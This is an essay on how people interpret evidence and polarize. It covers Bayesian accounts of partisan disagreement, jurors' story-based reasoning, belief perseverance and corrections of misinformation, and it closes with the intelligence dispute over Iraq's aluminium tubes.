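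The idea would explain why therapists introduce a phobic patient to dogs gradually. The patient may experience a caged dog at the far end of a corridor as harmless, and his fear can then weaken a little. Alexander also suggests that strong negative emotion reduces how much sensory information gets through. He extends the idea to politics, where a partisan might hear even a reasonable statement from the other side as sinister.

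Alexander acknowledges a gap in the theory. If people combined expectation and sensation in any reasonable way, each encounter with a friendly dog should slightly reduce a phobic person's fear, and enough encounters should cure it. He doesn't know why this doesn't happen, and says this part of the model needs more study. The success of gradual exposure doesn't settle the question. Some therapists now ask patients to predict exactly what the dog will do and then watch whether it does, so the benefit may come from seeing a specific prediction fail. A phobia also may not be a mistaken belief. Someone can know that dogs rarely bite and still fear them because a bite would be very bad.

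The idea of trapped priors seems weaker to me when applied to politics. People can see a dog for themselves, but most political evidence reaches them through someone else, and ordinary distrust of that person can explain why it fails to persuade them. The experiments on persuasion also count against the idea, since most people in them moved a little towards the evidence. Some people may well have trapped priors, but the typical partisan doesn't seem to.

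### Why whole groups move apart

It is easy to see how two particular people, such as Ann and Ben, could read ambiguous evidence in opposite ways. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) point out that it is harder to explain why, in the experiments, supporters of a policy as a group read the evidence one way and opponents read it the other.

The psychologist Scott Plous (1991) gave people an article about a false alarm that had put US nuclear forces on heightened alert. Officials realized the mistake within three minutes. Readers could conclude that nuclear deterrence is dangerous because the warning system failed, or safe because the safeguards worked. People who already thought deterrence made the country safer became more favourable to it, and people who thought the opposite became less favourable. If opinions about safeguards had nothing to do with opinions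 about deterrence, about as many pairs of people would have moved together as apart, and the groups would have stayed where they were. Plous concluded that people were interpreting the incident to suit their existing views.

Benoît and Dubra think earlier evidence had sorted the participants into groups. Most participants had heard of the false alarm before. Those who knew about it and still favoured deterrence were probably people who cared most about safeguards, so another story about safeguards working would reassure them further. Plous did find that people who cared about safeguards became more favourable to deterrence, while those who cared more about the initial failure became less so. He took this to mean that people chose whichever standard suited their opinion, but Benoît and Dubra say people may have based their opinion on the standard.

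Benoît and Dubra's theory, unlike a simple theory of bias, predicts that groups won't polarize over an unfamiliar kind of evidence, because nobody has been sorted by their reaction to it. Miller and colleagues found no polarization over affirmative action when the arguments seemed new to participants. The theory also predicts more polarization among experts and people with strong views, but the evidence for this is mixed. Plous found more among people highly involved in the issue, while Kuhn and Lao found that strength of opinion made no difference. Benoît and Dubra admit that nobody designed these experiments to test their theory and that other interpretations are possible.

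Their account also doesn't explain how people came to care about safeguards. If wishful thinking influenced that choice years ago, even a perfectly rational response to today's article will carry the old bias forward. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* makes a related objection, calling such updates only "locally rational" because two equally intelligent people can end up disagreeing depending on which evidence and which friends they happened to encounter first. A person who notices this has some reason to be less sure of her own starting point, but she still needs one, and she can't work out from this alone how much less sure to be.

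### Telling a wish from a prior

The political scientist Andrew Little has shown why this dispute is so hard to settle. Suppose an honest reading of the evidence would lead a woman to give a claim odds of 1 to 2, but wishful thinking always doubles her odds. She tells a researcher that the claim is 50% likely. After seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, she says 75%. Someone without this bias who started at 50% would also say 75%, and the two would give the researcher the same answers whatever further evidence they saw.

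Little's proof, which appears in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* and in a 2025 article, is more general. It shows that anyone whose wishes affect their beliefs in the way he models has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with different priors and no such wishes who would believe the same things after any evidence. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to the same information therefore can't show that either group is using motivated reasoning. Prior beliefs make experiments on whether skilled reasoners are more biased similarly hard to interpret. But Little's result also limits what the Bayesians can claim, because a rational explanation for someone's behaviour doesn't rule out that wishes played a part in it.

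This applies to Jern and colleagues' own explanation of the 1979 experiment. They suppose each student believed that researchers tend to find what they expect and that most experts disagreed with the student. With the probabilities they chose, a student who starts at 80% confidence in deterrence rises to about 88% after one study on each side, and a student who starts at 20% falls to about 12%. Nobody asked the students whether they held these beliefs. Jern and colleagues say only that the explanation is plausible and that the data cannot rule it out.

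To detect the influence of wishes on people's judgment, researchers need a situation in which priors can't have the same effect. One approach, used in Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020), is to ask people for a guess that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then get a message that the true answer is above or below the guess, and judge whether to trust it. Ann came to trust the commentator more because she already thought his claim was probably true. If she had thought it exactly 50% likely, his statement would have given her no reason to trust him more or less. Thaler's participants were in that position, and they still tended to trust messages that put the answer on the side they wanted.

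Another approach is to give people a new loyalty. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, ran two experiments with 1,411 people in total. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a personality test that supposedly sorted them into Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, but the researchers assigned the teams at random. Participants then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece". They more readily accepted statements that flattered their team, although the teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand.

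This is good evidence that loyalty alone can affect what people accept as true. The effect was small, but the loyalty was also weak. It is less clear how firmly people believe their answers, since someone who knows little about Nobel Prizes may answer "true" for her side much as she would cheer for it. A Bayesian could also argue that people who think well of themselves, and have just heard that they resemble Spaniards, have some reason to think well of Spain. That seems strained to me, but Little's result suggests that people can usually find a Bayesian explanation of this kind.

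*Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) studied real political loyalties, with 4,010 participants across four studies. Some participants rated the quality of a study's methods before learning its results, and others rated the same methods afterwards. Knowing the results changed the ratings. The dissertation behind the paper, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022), found that partisans marked down studies with unwelcome results more than they marked up studies with welcome ones.

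A surprising result can be a fair reason to suspect the methods, so Celniker and Ditto also measured what people expected to be true and what they preferred. They found that each affected the ratings separately. The effect of preference matters most here, though the questions about beliefs may have missed part of people's priors, which the questions about preferences then picked up.

The Bayesians have established that people can polarize without any motive, and that many older experiments could not distinguish this from motivated reasoning. Newer experiments make it hard to maintain that preferences never matter. They don't measure how much of an ordinary political disagreement comes from preferences, and the best recent test suggests that the amount depends on what people are doing.

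*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) relies on the fact that Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in. In the first study, people learned which party's members supported a ballot proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reasons, the endorsement should matter more when it comes first. The order made no difference, even though endorsements had more than twice as much influence on voting intentions as a reason in favour did, which many researchers would have taken as a sign of bias.

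In the second study, Little and Nunnari removed the party information and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Some people learned their side only after reading the information. In that group, arguing in favour rather than against raised the stated likelihood of a yes vote by about 7%. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

The order of information can affect people's conclusions for other reasons, such as what they remember, and the test would miss a wish that influenced people only after they had seen all of it. Still, the contrast between the two studies is striking. Little and Nunnari speculate that motivated reasoning may be less of a problem among ordinary voters than among politicians and activists, who spend much of their time arguing.

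## How explanations form and outlive their evidence

Courts try to seat jurors who have no stake in a case and know little about it. Jurors therefore start a trial without a story about what happened, but most have one by the time they vote. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how jurors form these stories. Other psychologists have studied how a favoured conclusion changes people's view of the evidence, and why a belief can outlast its evidence.

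### Turning testimony into a story

Jurors hear trial evidence out of order and with gaps. Witnesses describe parts of the same evening days apart, nobody saw some of the important events, and the rules of evidence often keep out what people felt or intended. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that jurors build a story about who did what and why, filling the gaps from what they know about similar events. They then look for the verdict that best fits the story. A juror whose story has the defendant "pinned against a wall", for example, must decide whether that counts as "unable to escape" under the law of self-defence. According to this theory, called the story model, jurors base their verdict on the story and not directly on the testimony.

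According to *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996), jurors are more likely to accept a story if it accounts for most of the evidence, does not contradict itself, resembles the way things usually happen, and has no important parts missing, such as a motive. They will be less sure of even a very good story if another one explains the evidence equally well.

The first study to support the model, Pennington and Hastie's *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), used people from real jury pools. Those who chose different verdicts had built different stories, but they understood the verdicts in much the same way. In a second study, people were more likely to say they recognized a sentence as trial testimony if it belonged to the story behind their verdict, even when nobody had said it. But both results could also have occurred if people chose a verdict first and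 then made up a story to justify it.

Pennington and Hastie tested whether stories cause verdicts by making one side's story easier to build. They reduced a real murder case, in which the defendant claimed self-defence, to 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence, and played a recording of them to 130 college students. Each side's statements came either in the order the events happened (story order) or in the order witnesses mentioned them at the original trial (witness order). The prosecution always went first. The table shows how many students in each group voted guilty.

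| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The students all heard the same hundred statements, yet the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%. On average, putting the prosecution's case in story order raised the rate by a little over 20 percentage points, and putting the defence's case in story order lowered it by about 25. The exact percentages are unreliable because the groups were small (around 32 people each, if the students were evenly divided), but a 47-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

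Later experiments make it less likely that the students simply lost track of the jumbled case, because people remembered the evidence about equally well whatever order it came in. In those experiments, the story model described people well when they judged the whole case at the end, but when they had to give an opinion after each block of evidence, they behaved more as if they were adding up points for each side.

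One 1987 result doesn't fit the model very well. Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the others. Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted this, and took it as a sign that the strength of the rival story matters. But by their own account, two good stories should make a juror less confident.

A weak rival story can also help the side it opposes. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) cites an experiment in which jurors returned more guilty verdicts after hearing a weak defence story than after hearing none. Jurors may treat a poor alternative as a sign that nobody could find a better one.

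The first story people hear does not always determine their conclusion. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) describes a mock trial in which some people heard the incriminating evidence first and others heard a balanced mixture throughout. Halfway through, those who had heard only incriminating evidence leaned strongly towards conviction, but this lean did not last.

Jurors use stories to interpret the law as well as the facts. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington report that mock jurors often struggled with an instruction that someone claiming self-defence must "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Many imagined what the defendant should have done that evening, decided that he should never have been at the scene, and concluded that he had lost his right to claim self-defence, which is not what the instruction means.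 Hastie and Pennington also watched four trial judges work through similar material. The judges built stories too, but spent much more time on whether witnesses were credible and how strongly each fact supported the next. Four judges are too few to establish much, but training plausibly changes which parts of a story people check.

Not everyone reasons through stories. When Hastie and his colleagues asked twenty students to think aloud about a civil case, fifteen relied mainly on a chronological narrative. Three worked through the legal requirements instead, and the other two fit none of the expected types.

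### Two stories about the same blood

Jurors in the 1995 trial of O.J. Simpson, a former football player accused of murdering his ex-wife Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman, heard two well-developed stories. The prosecution said that Simpson, a jealous and violent man, killed them both during a short gap in his evening and left a trail of blood from the scene to his home. One of the defence's stories was that the police decided within hours that Simpson was guilty, and that a racist detective, Mark Fuhrman, planted blood to secure a conviction.

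The blood on Simpson's socks fits either story. A juror's view of it depends on how likely she thinks police are to plant evidence, which depends on what she has seen and heard of the police. Hastie and Pennington point out that Black Americans knew many more accounts of police racism and brutality than white Americans did, often from their own families. They think this helps explain why the two groups reacted so differently to Simpson's acquittal. If so, the disagreement resembles the one between the two doctors with different beliefs about a patient's blood sugar, and neither group necessarily reasoned badly.

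This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Hastie and Pennington had only sketchy information about the actual jurors and were explaining a verdict they already knew. They also acknowledge elsewhere that they had not studied racially charged cases. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) suggest that people's opinions of the trial may partly have reflected a wish to affirm their racial identity and solidarity. Both influences could have been at work, and we can't separate them by looking at reactions to the verdict.

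### How a verdict changes the evidence

In the story model, jurors use evidence to build a story and then use the story to choose a verdict. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, found that the verdict people are moving towards also changes their views of the arguments for and against it, including arguments that have little to do with one another.

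They asked 54 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to decide an invented libel case. Jack Smith, an unhappy shareholder in a software company called Quest, posted a gloomy message about it on an online bulletin board for investors. Quest's share price collapsed, the company went bankrupt, and it sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points:

- whether Smith's message was well-founded
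- whether the message or bad management had ruined the company
- whether he had acted from spite or to protect other investors
- whether he had broken a company rule about notifying management first
- whether the law should regulate speech on the internet
- whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which could be sued for libel, or a telephone system, which could not

Before the students heard of Quest, they answered questions on the same six points, presented as separate problems about other people and companies. After reading the case and giving a verdict, they rated the arguments again. The main analysis covered 48 students, of whom 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. The even split suggests that the case was hard to call, but three-quarters of the students rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

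Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings to a scale from −5, for full agreement with Smith, to 5, for full agreement with Quest. At first, students who later chose Quest averaged 0.37 and those who later chose Smith averaged −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Both groups had read the same case, so its contents alone can't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

Students' opinions on the arguments also became linked. Before the case, a student's opinion on one point did little to predict her opinion on another. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, only two were positive and large enough to rule out chance before the case, compared with 20 afterwards. At first, students mildly agreed that the internet was like a newspaper and that it was like a telephone system. By the end, most who accepted one comparison rejected the other.

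Some of this could be sound reasoning. If Smith acted from spite, he may have been less careful about the truth, so it makes sense to link those two points. What the internet resembles has much less bearing on whether bad managers ruined Quest. The groups may also have differed from the start. Students who later sided with Quest had been more willing to have the law regulate the internet, averaging 1.96 on that question against −1.09 for the others. This would be a good reason for the groups to reach different verdicts, but not to disagree about Smith's motives.

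People might also choose a verdict first and then adjust their ratings to justify it. To check, Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to hold off on a decision until they heard from another judge, and had them rate the arguments while they waited. The ratings had already shifted, and barely changed once the students gave a final verdict. This suggests that the shift helps people decide. However, the students had stated a "preliminary leaning" just before rating the arguments, so some may have been defending that. Six of the 30 later changed sides, so the leaning was not a firm commitment for everyone.

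In a second experiment, 19 students rated the points, decided the case a week later, and a week after that tried to recall their original ratings. Those who had decided for Smith remembered an average of −1.32, but their actual average was −0.30. They seem to have believed they had always agreed with him that strongly. Those who had decided for Quest remembered their average almost exactly. With so few students, the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, people tend to underestimate how much a decision has changed their opinions.

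Holyoak and Simon also changed the information students received about one disputed point. More students then decided for the side that the new information favoured, and their ratings of the other points shifted too, although those points had little or nothing to do with it. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment provided, because the researchers chose where the change would begin.

### Why the pieces fall into line

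Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, explain these results with a theory they call coherence-based reasoning. They treat each belief, piece of evidence and possible conclusion as a point in a network, with a strength that represents how firmly the person accepts it. Points that support each other are joined by positive links and strengthen each other, while points that conflict are joined by negative links and weaken each other. This continues until the strengths stop changing.

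To measure how coherent a network is, one multiplies the strengths of each linked pair by the weight of their link and adds up the results. Suppose a juror fully favours Quest, with a strength of 1. She gives a strength of 0.5 both to the claim that Smith acted from spite, which helps Quest, and to the claim that bad management ruined the company, which hurts it. If the links from these claims to the verdict have weights of 1 and −1, the total is

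(1 × 0.5 × 1) + (1 × 0.5 × −1) = 0

If she raises the first claim to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.2, the total becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Her beliefs now fit together better, but she has learned nothing new about Smith or Quest.

The same process helps people read. Simon and Read give the example of a smudged three-letter word. The first and last letters could each be B or D, and the middle letter could be E or F. Of the eight combinations, only "bed" is an English word. A reader recognizes it at once and then sees each smudge as the right letter. It is reasonable here to let the conclusion determine how the evidence is read, because knowing English is a good guide to what someone wrote.

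Irrelevant information can distort judgment when it enters the network. In one experiment that Simon and Read describe, people judged whether a student named Debbie Miller had cheated on an exam. Half of them learned that a drunk driver had killed her brother. This made them more sympathetic to her. They also interpreted the facts of the case as more favourable to her and were more likely to think she hadn't cheated. A computer model of this kind of network produced a similar pattern, and its values had a correlation of 0.68 with people's average ratings.

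The theory explains why people can be so confident about an evenly balanced case. The more they adjust the evidence to fit their conclusion, the more one-sided it looks to them and the more confident they become. This is similar to the double-counting that made Ben too sure of his view of the commentator.

It is less secure as an account of bias in general. Simon and Read accept the earlier findings on bias as given and don't examine where people's beliefs and preferences come from. They also allow firmly held beliefs to resist the pull towards coherence. That is sensible, but unless researchers measure beforehand how firmly people hold each belief, they could explain almost any result by saying that one belief was stronger than another.

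### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Once a conclusion has changed how someone sees the evidence around it, taking away the original evidence may not undo the change. When a belief survives in this way, psychologists call it belief perseverance. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) studied it in 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all women. They told each participant that she had done well or badly at an unfamiliar task, then revealed that they had assigned the results at random before she began. Participants' opinions of their own ability still reflected the false results.

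In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) examined whether explanations help such beliefs persist. They gave people case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one not. For some participants the successful firefighter took risks, and for others the successful one was cautious. Some then explained in writing why risk-taking and success should be related in that way. Either relationship is easy to explain, since a bold firefighter will go into a burning building that others avoid, and a cautious one will notice when the roof is about to fall.

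Anderson and his colleagues then told participants that the firefighters were fictitious. People still tended to believe what the case studies had suggested, especially if they had written an explanation. Wishful thinking probably contributed little, since few students care whether firefighters should take risks.

These participants' reasoning is partly defensible. A woman who has thought of a good reason why caution helps firefighters still has that reason after the case study turns out to be false, because it came from her own knowledge of fires. But she would have thought of an equally good reason for the opposite conclusion if she had received the other case study. The researchers assigned the case studies at random, so the difference that remained between the groups had nothing to do with firefighters.

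In *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, Anderson and New propose that people judge a claim partly by how easily they can think of causal arguments for and against it. A false case study makes the arguments for one side easier to recall, and withdrawing it doesn't make them harder to recall. An explanation can create a belief even when no evidence is offered. Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, describes a 1977 study in which people who explained how an event might happen in a person's life then thought it more likely to happen. In *Belief perseverance, biased assimilation, and covariation detection*, Anderson and Kellam (1992) also used this method, giving people beliefs about firefighters only by having them explain a hypothetical relationship.

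When a belief matters more to people, they can also defend it because it is part of their identity. Cohen and his colleagues gave 72 students with strong views on the death penalty a report attacking those views. Beforehand, some wrote about a quality they valued in themselves, such as their sense of humour, and others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. The first group found the report more persuasive. The writing exercise gave them no new arguments about the death penalty, so part of the resistance seems to have come from what the belief meant to the students.

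### The warehouse fire

*Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, a 1994 study by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, examined how people handle a correction in the middle of a story. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that someone had carelessly stored cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders in a closet. A later message corrected this, saying the closet had been empty.

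Participants then answered questions about the fire, such as why there was so much smoke. Many still blamed the paint and gas, even though they could recall the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

When Johnson and Seifert also gave readers evidence of arson, the readers relied much less on the paint and gas. The empty closet ruled out one cause but left the smoke and explosions unexplained. Arson explained them, so readers could stop blaming the paint and still have an explanation.

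Some people who keep using a withdrawn claim have understood the correction but may not believe it. In *Failure to Accept Retractions* (2020), the psychologists Andrea O'Rear and Gabriel Radvansky found that disbelief accounted for part of the effect. Such disbelief can be reasonable. A reader may wonder why anyone would report paint and gas cylinders in an empty closet, and suspect that the owner is covering something up.

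Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Sally Chan and colleagues, pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Even after a correction, people who had received false information differed from people who never had by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, a large difference. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky's 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies, with about 6,500 participants, found that false information had only a small influence on average after correction, a correlation of about 0.05. The two teams pooled different sets of studies, which may account for much of the gap, and neither average is a safe guide to a particular case.

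Their findings about when corrections fail are probably more useful. Chan and her colleagues found that false information persisted more when people had come up with reasons to support it, which agrees with the firefighter experiments. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, and worse when people had heard the false claim several times or the correction came later.

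These experiments help explain why a sound objection can have so little effect in an argument. Someone may keep a conclusion after learning that a piece of evidence for it is false, because the objection doesn't explain the other things she was using the conclusion to explain. She would do better to say that she doesn't know the cause, but people seem to find this hard. Institutions can find it hard too, as American intelligence agencies did with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

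Offering a rival explanation works better, but it has risks. A false explanation can replace the original just as well as a true one, so a person who stops blaming the paint and blames arson instead is still wrong if there was no arsonist. The mock trials also suggest that a weak rival can leave people more confident in the original story than if they had heard no rival at all.

### Explaining the opposite

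If people hold on to a belief because they have explained only one side, explaining the other may help. Anderson tested two ways of doing this in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*, using beliefs like those about firefighters. In inoculation, people explained both possible relationships before they saw any data. In counter-explanation, people who had already formed a belief from the data explained why the opposite might be true. Counter-explanation made people less likely to keep a belief after its evidence was gone.

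Asking people to consider the opposite result, as in the death penalty experiments, makes them apply the same standard to both sides. In counter-explanation, people produce an argument they didn't have before, so it may help even someone who has judged every study fairly.

In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), the psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that explaining an alternative outcome reduced the bias as long as the alternative was plausible, even if it wasn't the exact opposite of the original. This was apparently because it led people to think of further possibilities. The finding suggests that someone who wants to test her own view should look for the best rival explanation, which may not be the one most opposed to hers.

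Counter-explanation doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely whether or not it is, so counter-explanation may work partly by adding a second bias that offsets the first. This was clearly an improvement in the firefighter experiments, because the researchers had invented the evidence and any belief based on it was unwarranted. In a real dispute, someone whose first explanation was correct could talk herself out of it. She can reduce this risk by going back to the evidence and checking which explanation accounts for more of it.

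## Iraq's aluminium tubes

Researchers invented most of the evidence in the experiments described so far. In 2001, American intelligence agencies began to disagree about a real object, an aluminium tube, and investigators later established what it was for. Most of the agencies reached the wrong conclusion, even though they had samples of the tube and specialists to examine them.

In early 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, according to The New York Times. The samples they examined came from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq that June. Each tube was 81 mm across and about 900 mm long, with walls 3.3 mm thick.

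The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium used in bombs. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which holds most of the US government's nuclear expertise, thought they were bodies for an 81 mm artillery rocket. Iraq already made this rocket, the Nasser 81, which it had copied from an Italian aircraft rocket, the Medusa.

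In a joint National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002, most US intelligence agencies called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the team sent to find the weapons, concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. The fullest account of the mistake is the *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

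### The evidence, piece by piece

The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) argued that the tubes' material, dimensions, cost and precision all went far beyond what a rocket needed. How strongly each feature counts as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the feature would be if the tubes were for centrifuges with how probable it would be if they were for rockets.

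The hard alloy used in the tubes, 7075-T6, was weak evidence at best that they were meant for centrifuges. Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had used it in rockets. Iraq had too, and told UN nuclear inspectors so in 1996, when it declared a stock that the Department of Energy put at over 65,000 tubes. Iraq would almost certainly have ordered this alloy to restock its Nasser 81 rockets. It might also have ordered it for centrifuges, although its best rotors before the 1991 Gulf War had been carbon fibre.

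The dimensions were much more informative. They matched the tubes in Iraq's existing rockets exactly, down to the thickness of the walls. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of such a match at 90% if Iraq was making rockets and 5% if it was making centrifuges. The match then favours rockets by 18 to 1, and even if she began 90% sure of centrifuges, she should end up at 33%. (These numbers are only illustrative, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that make the match unimportant.)

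The CIA, however, said the tubes nearly matched one old centrifuge design, the Zippe, and were similar to another, the Beams, which Iraq had tried before the war. Specialists at the Department of Energy replied that the walls were too thick for a good Zippe machine and that nobody had ever got the Beams design past the pilot stage. Tests at the department's Oak Ridge laboratory found that the tubes could enrich uranium, but Iraq's earlier carbon-fibre design had four to five times the capacity. The CIA reasonably answered that Iraq would build what it could, and aluminium rotors were the only kind it had made without much foreign help.

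The size of the order fitted that answer badly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these inferior machines to make one bomb a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country building a bomb had run so many. A rocket factory, however, uses up tubes quickly. A British inquiry examined Iraqi records showing that the country's rocket plant used roughly 100,000 tubes between 1989 and 1996.

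The tolerances, or how far each measurement could stray from its target, were the CIA's best evidence. They looked too strict for a cheap rocket that armies fire in barrages. The Iraq Survey Group later traced them to a committee Iraq set up in 2000 because its rockets were landing too far apart.

| | Rocket drawing, 1997 | After the 2000 committee |
|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter | 81.0 mm, ± 0.2 | 81.0 mm, + 0 / − 0.1 |
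| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm, + 0.1 / − 0.3 | 74.4 mm, + 0.1 / − 0 |
| Mass | 1,820 g, ± 150 | 1,828 g, ± 30 |

Some of the precision seems to have come from fear. The head of Iraq's military industries was a rigid manager who made unreasonable demands. According to the Survey Group, the lead production engineer set the tolerance for wall evenness at 0.05 mm, though the rocket needed only 0.1 mm, to make sure the tubes passed inspection. American analysts could hardly have known this, but Energy's specialists had already noted that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy foreign equipment. As Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* explains the argument, engineers who doubt their own skill try to match the original as closely as they can.

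The specifications were also odd for a centrifuge. They were looser than those Iraq had used for centrifuges before, and Iraq would have had to machine metal off the tubes to turn them into rotors, so there was little point in paying for precise surfaces. The CIA and DIA saw that the tolerances were surprising for rockets and counted this in favour of centrifuges. They gave too little weight to how surprising the tolerances were for centrifuges, and evidence that is improbable under both explanations may give little reason to favour either.

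The price was also weak evidence of how much Iraq wanted the tubes. The National Intelligence Estimate described up to $17.50 a tube as high and cited it as a sign of Iraq's interest, but an American manufacturer had quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 a tube, without the tight tolerances.

Iraq had also been secretive about the tubes. According to an account printed by National Review, the Iraqi agent tried to get the seized shipment released by claiming that the tubes were for race car parts in Lebanon. By the same account, UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying the tubes for any purpose, so although the lie sounds damning, a buyer who wanted them for rockets would have had to lie too.

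According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Energy Department experts also said there was no sign of Iraq trying to buy the hundreds of thousands of other specialised parts that a centrifuge plant needs. The Estimate cited attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, but these have other uses, and the sources on the magnets linked them to missiles.

### One mistake supporting another

Some of the error came from ignorance. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, advised that the tubes would make poor rockets because their walls were too thick. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket. The Department of Energy had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received the report. Their advice nonetheless made the CIA more confident in its view.

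A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa rocket to see whether the tubes would fit a copy of it. The agency rejected the request in early September 2002, saying that the tubes were for centrifuges and that it did not need the information.

New tests did not settle the matter. In January 2003 CIA contractors spun the tubes to see if they could survive the speeds a centrifuge requires. The first results suggested that they could not. The CIA objected that the testers had confused equipment failures with tube failures, and the contractors issued a correction showing that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Energy Department did not accept the correction. The CIA's objection may have been sound, but given the experiments on unwelcome evidence described earlier, the agency may not have looked as hard for a fault if the tubes had passed. In any case,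 the agencies were disputing what Iraq wanted the tubes for, since they all already agreed that the tubes could be made to work in a centrifuge.

The deeper problem was circular reasoning. Analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges partly because they assumed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and then cited the tubes as the main evidence that it was. These were separate claims, since a country with a secret bomb programme may also need rockets. The Department of Energy treated them separately and was right about the tubes. It still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, on evidence the WMD Commission considered very thin, including a report of uranium from Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. The State Department's intelligence bureau was the only agency to dissent on both points. It said that Iraq's known activities did not "add up to a compelling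 case", in the wording reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment.

### The lesson of 1991

The assumption had a reasonable basis. In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, partly because they had detected no coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, inspectors found a large programme that was much closer to success than almost anyone had expected. Iraq went on hiding parts of it until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and many documents came to light.

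Analysts learned that Iraq could hide a nuclear programme from them, so a lack of evidence did not prove there was no programme. They applied this lesson with some care through the 1990s. In 1997 they reported no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme, and after Iraq forced out the inspectors in 1998 they noted only that it now had more opportunity to do so. As late as December 2000 they judged that it had taken no major steps towards restarting it. They changed their minds within about a year because of the tubes. The WMD Commission thought that the original hypothesis was "not unreasonable" but had "hardened into a presumption", so analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

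British analysts knew the same history and were more cautious. In March 2002 their Joint Intelligence Committee reported that it had no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear programme. Lord Butler's inquiry (2004) approved of this caution and said the committee had been right to take the nuclear possibility seriously. It also criticised the government's public dossier on Iraq's weapons for leaving out how much re-engineering the tubes would need. Butler saw a general tendency to overreact to earlier mistakes, and said that people remember underestimates of a threat and forget overestimates.

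### When finding nothing means something

If a country is good at hiding things, a failure to find a weapons programme is weak evidence that it has none. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a programme exists, and an 80% chance that she would miss it if it did. If there is no programme, she will certainly find nothing. Finding nothing then lowers her estimate only to 55%. If she had just a 30% chance of missing a programme, finding nothing would lower her estimate to 31%.

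Analysts who remembered 1991 were therefore right to give less weight to a lack of evidence. But in this example, a lack of evidence can't raise their estimate. Even if Iraq could hide a programme perfectly, finding nothing would leave the estimate at 60%.

Missing evidence does justify some suspicion when an innocent country would have been able to produce it. Iraq had declared weapons stocks in the past and could not account for all of them, which was a fair reason to suspect it. It later emerged that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 without international supervision, which made it hard to convince inspectors that the weapons were gone.

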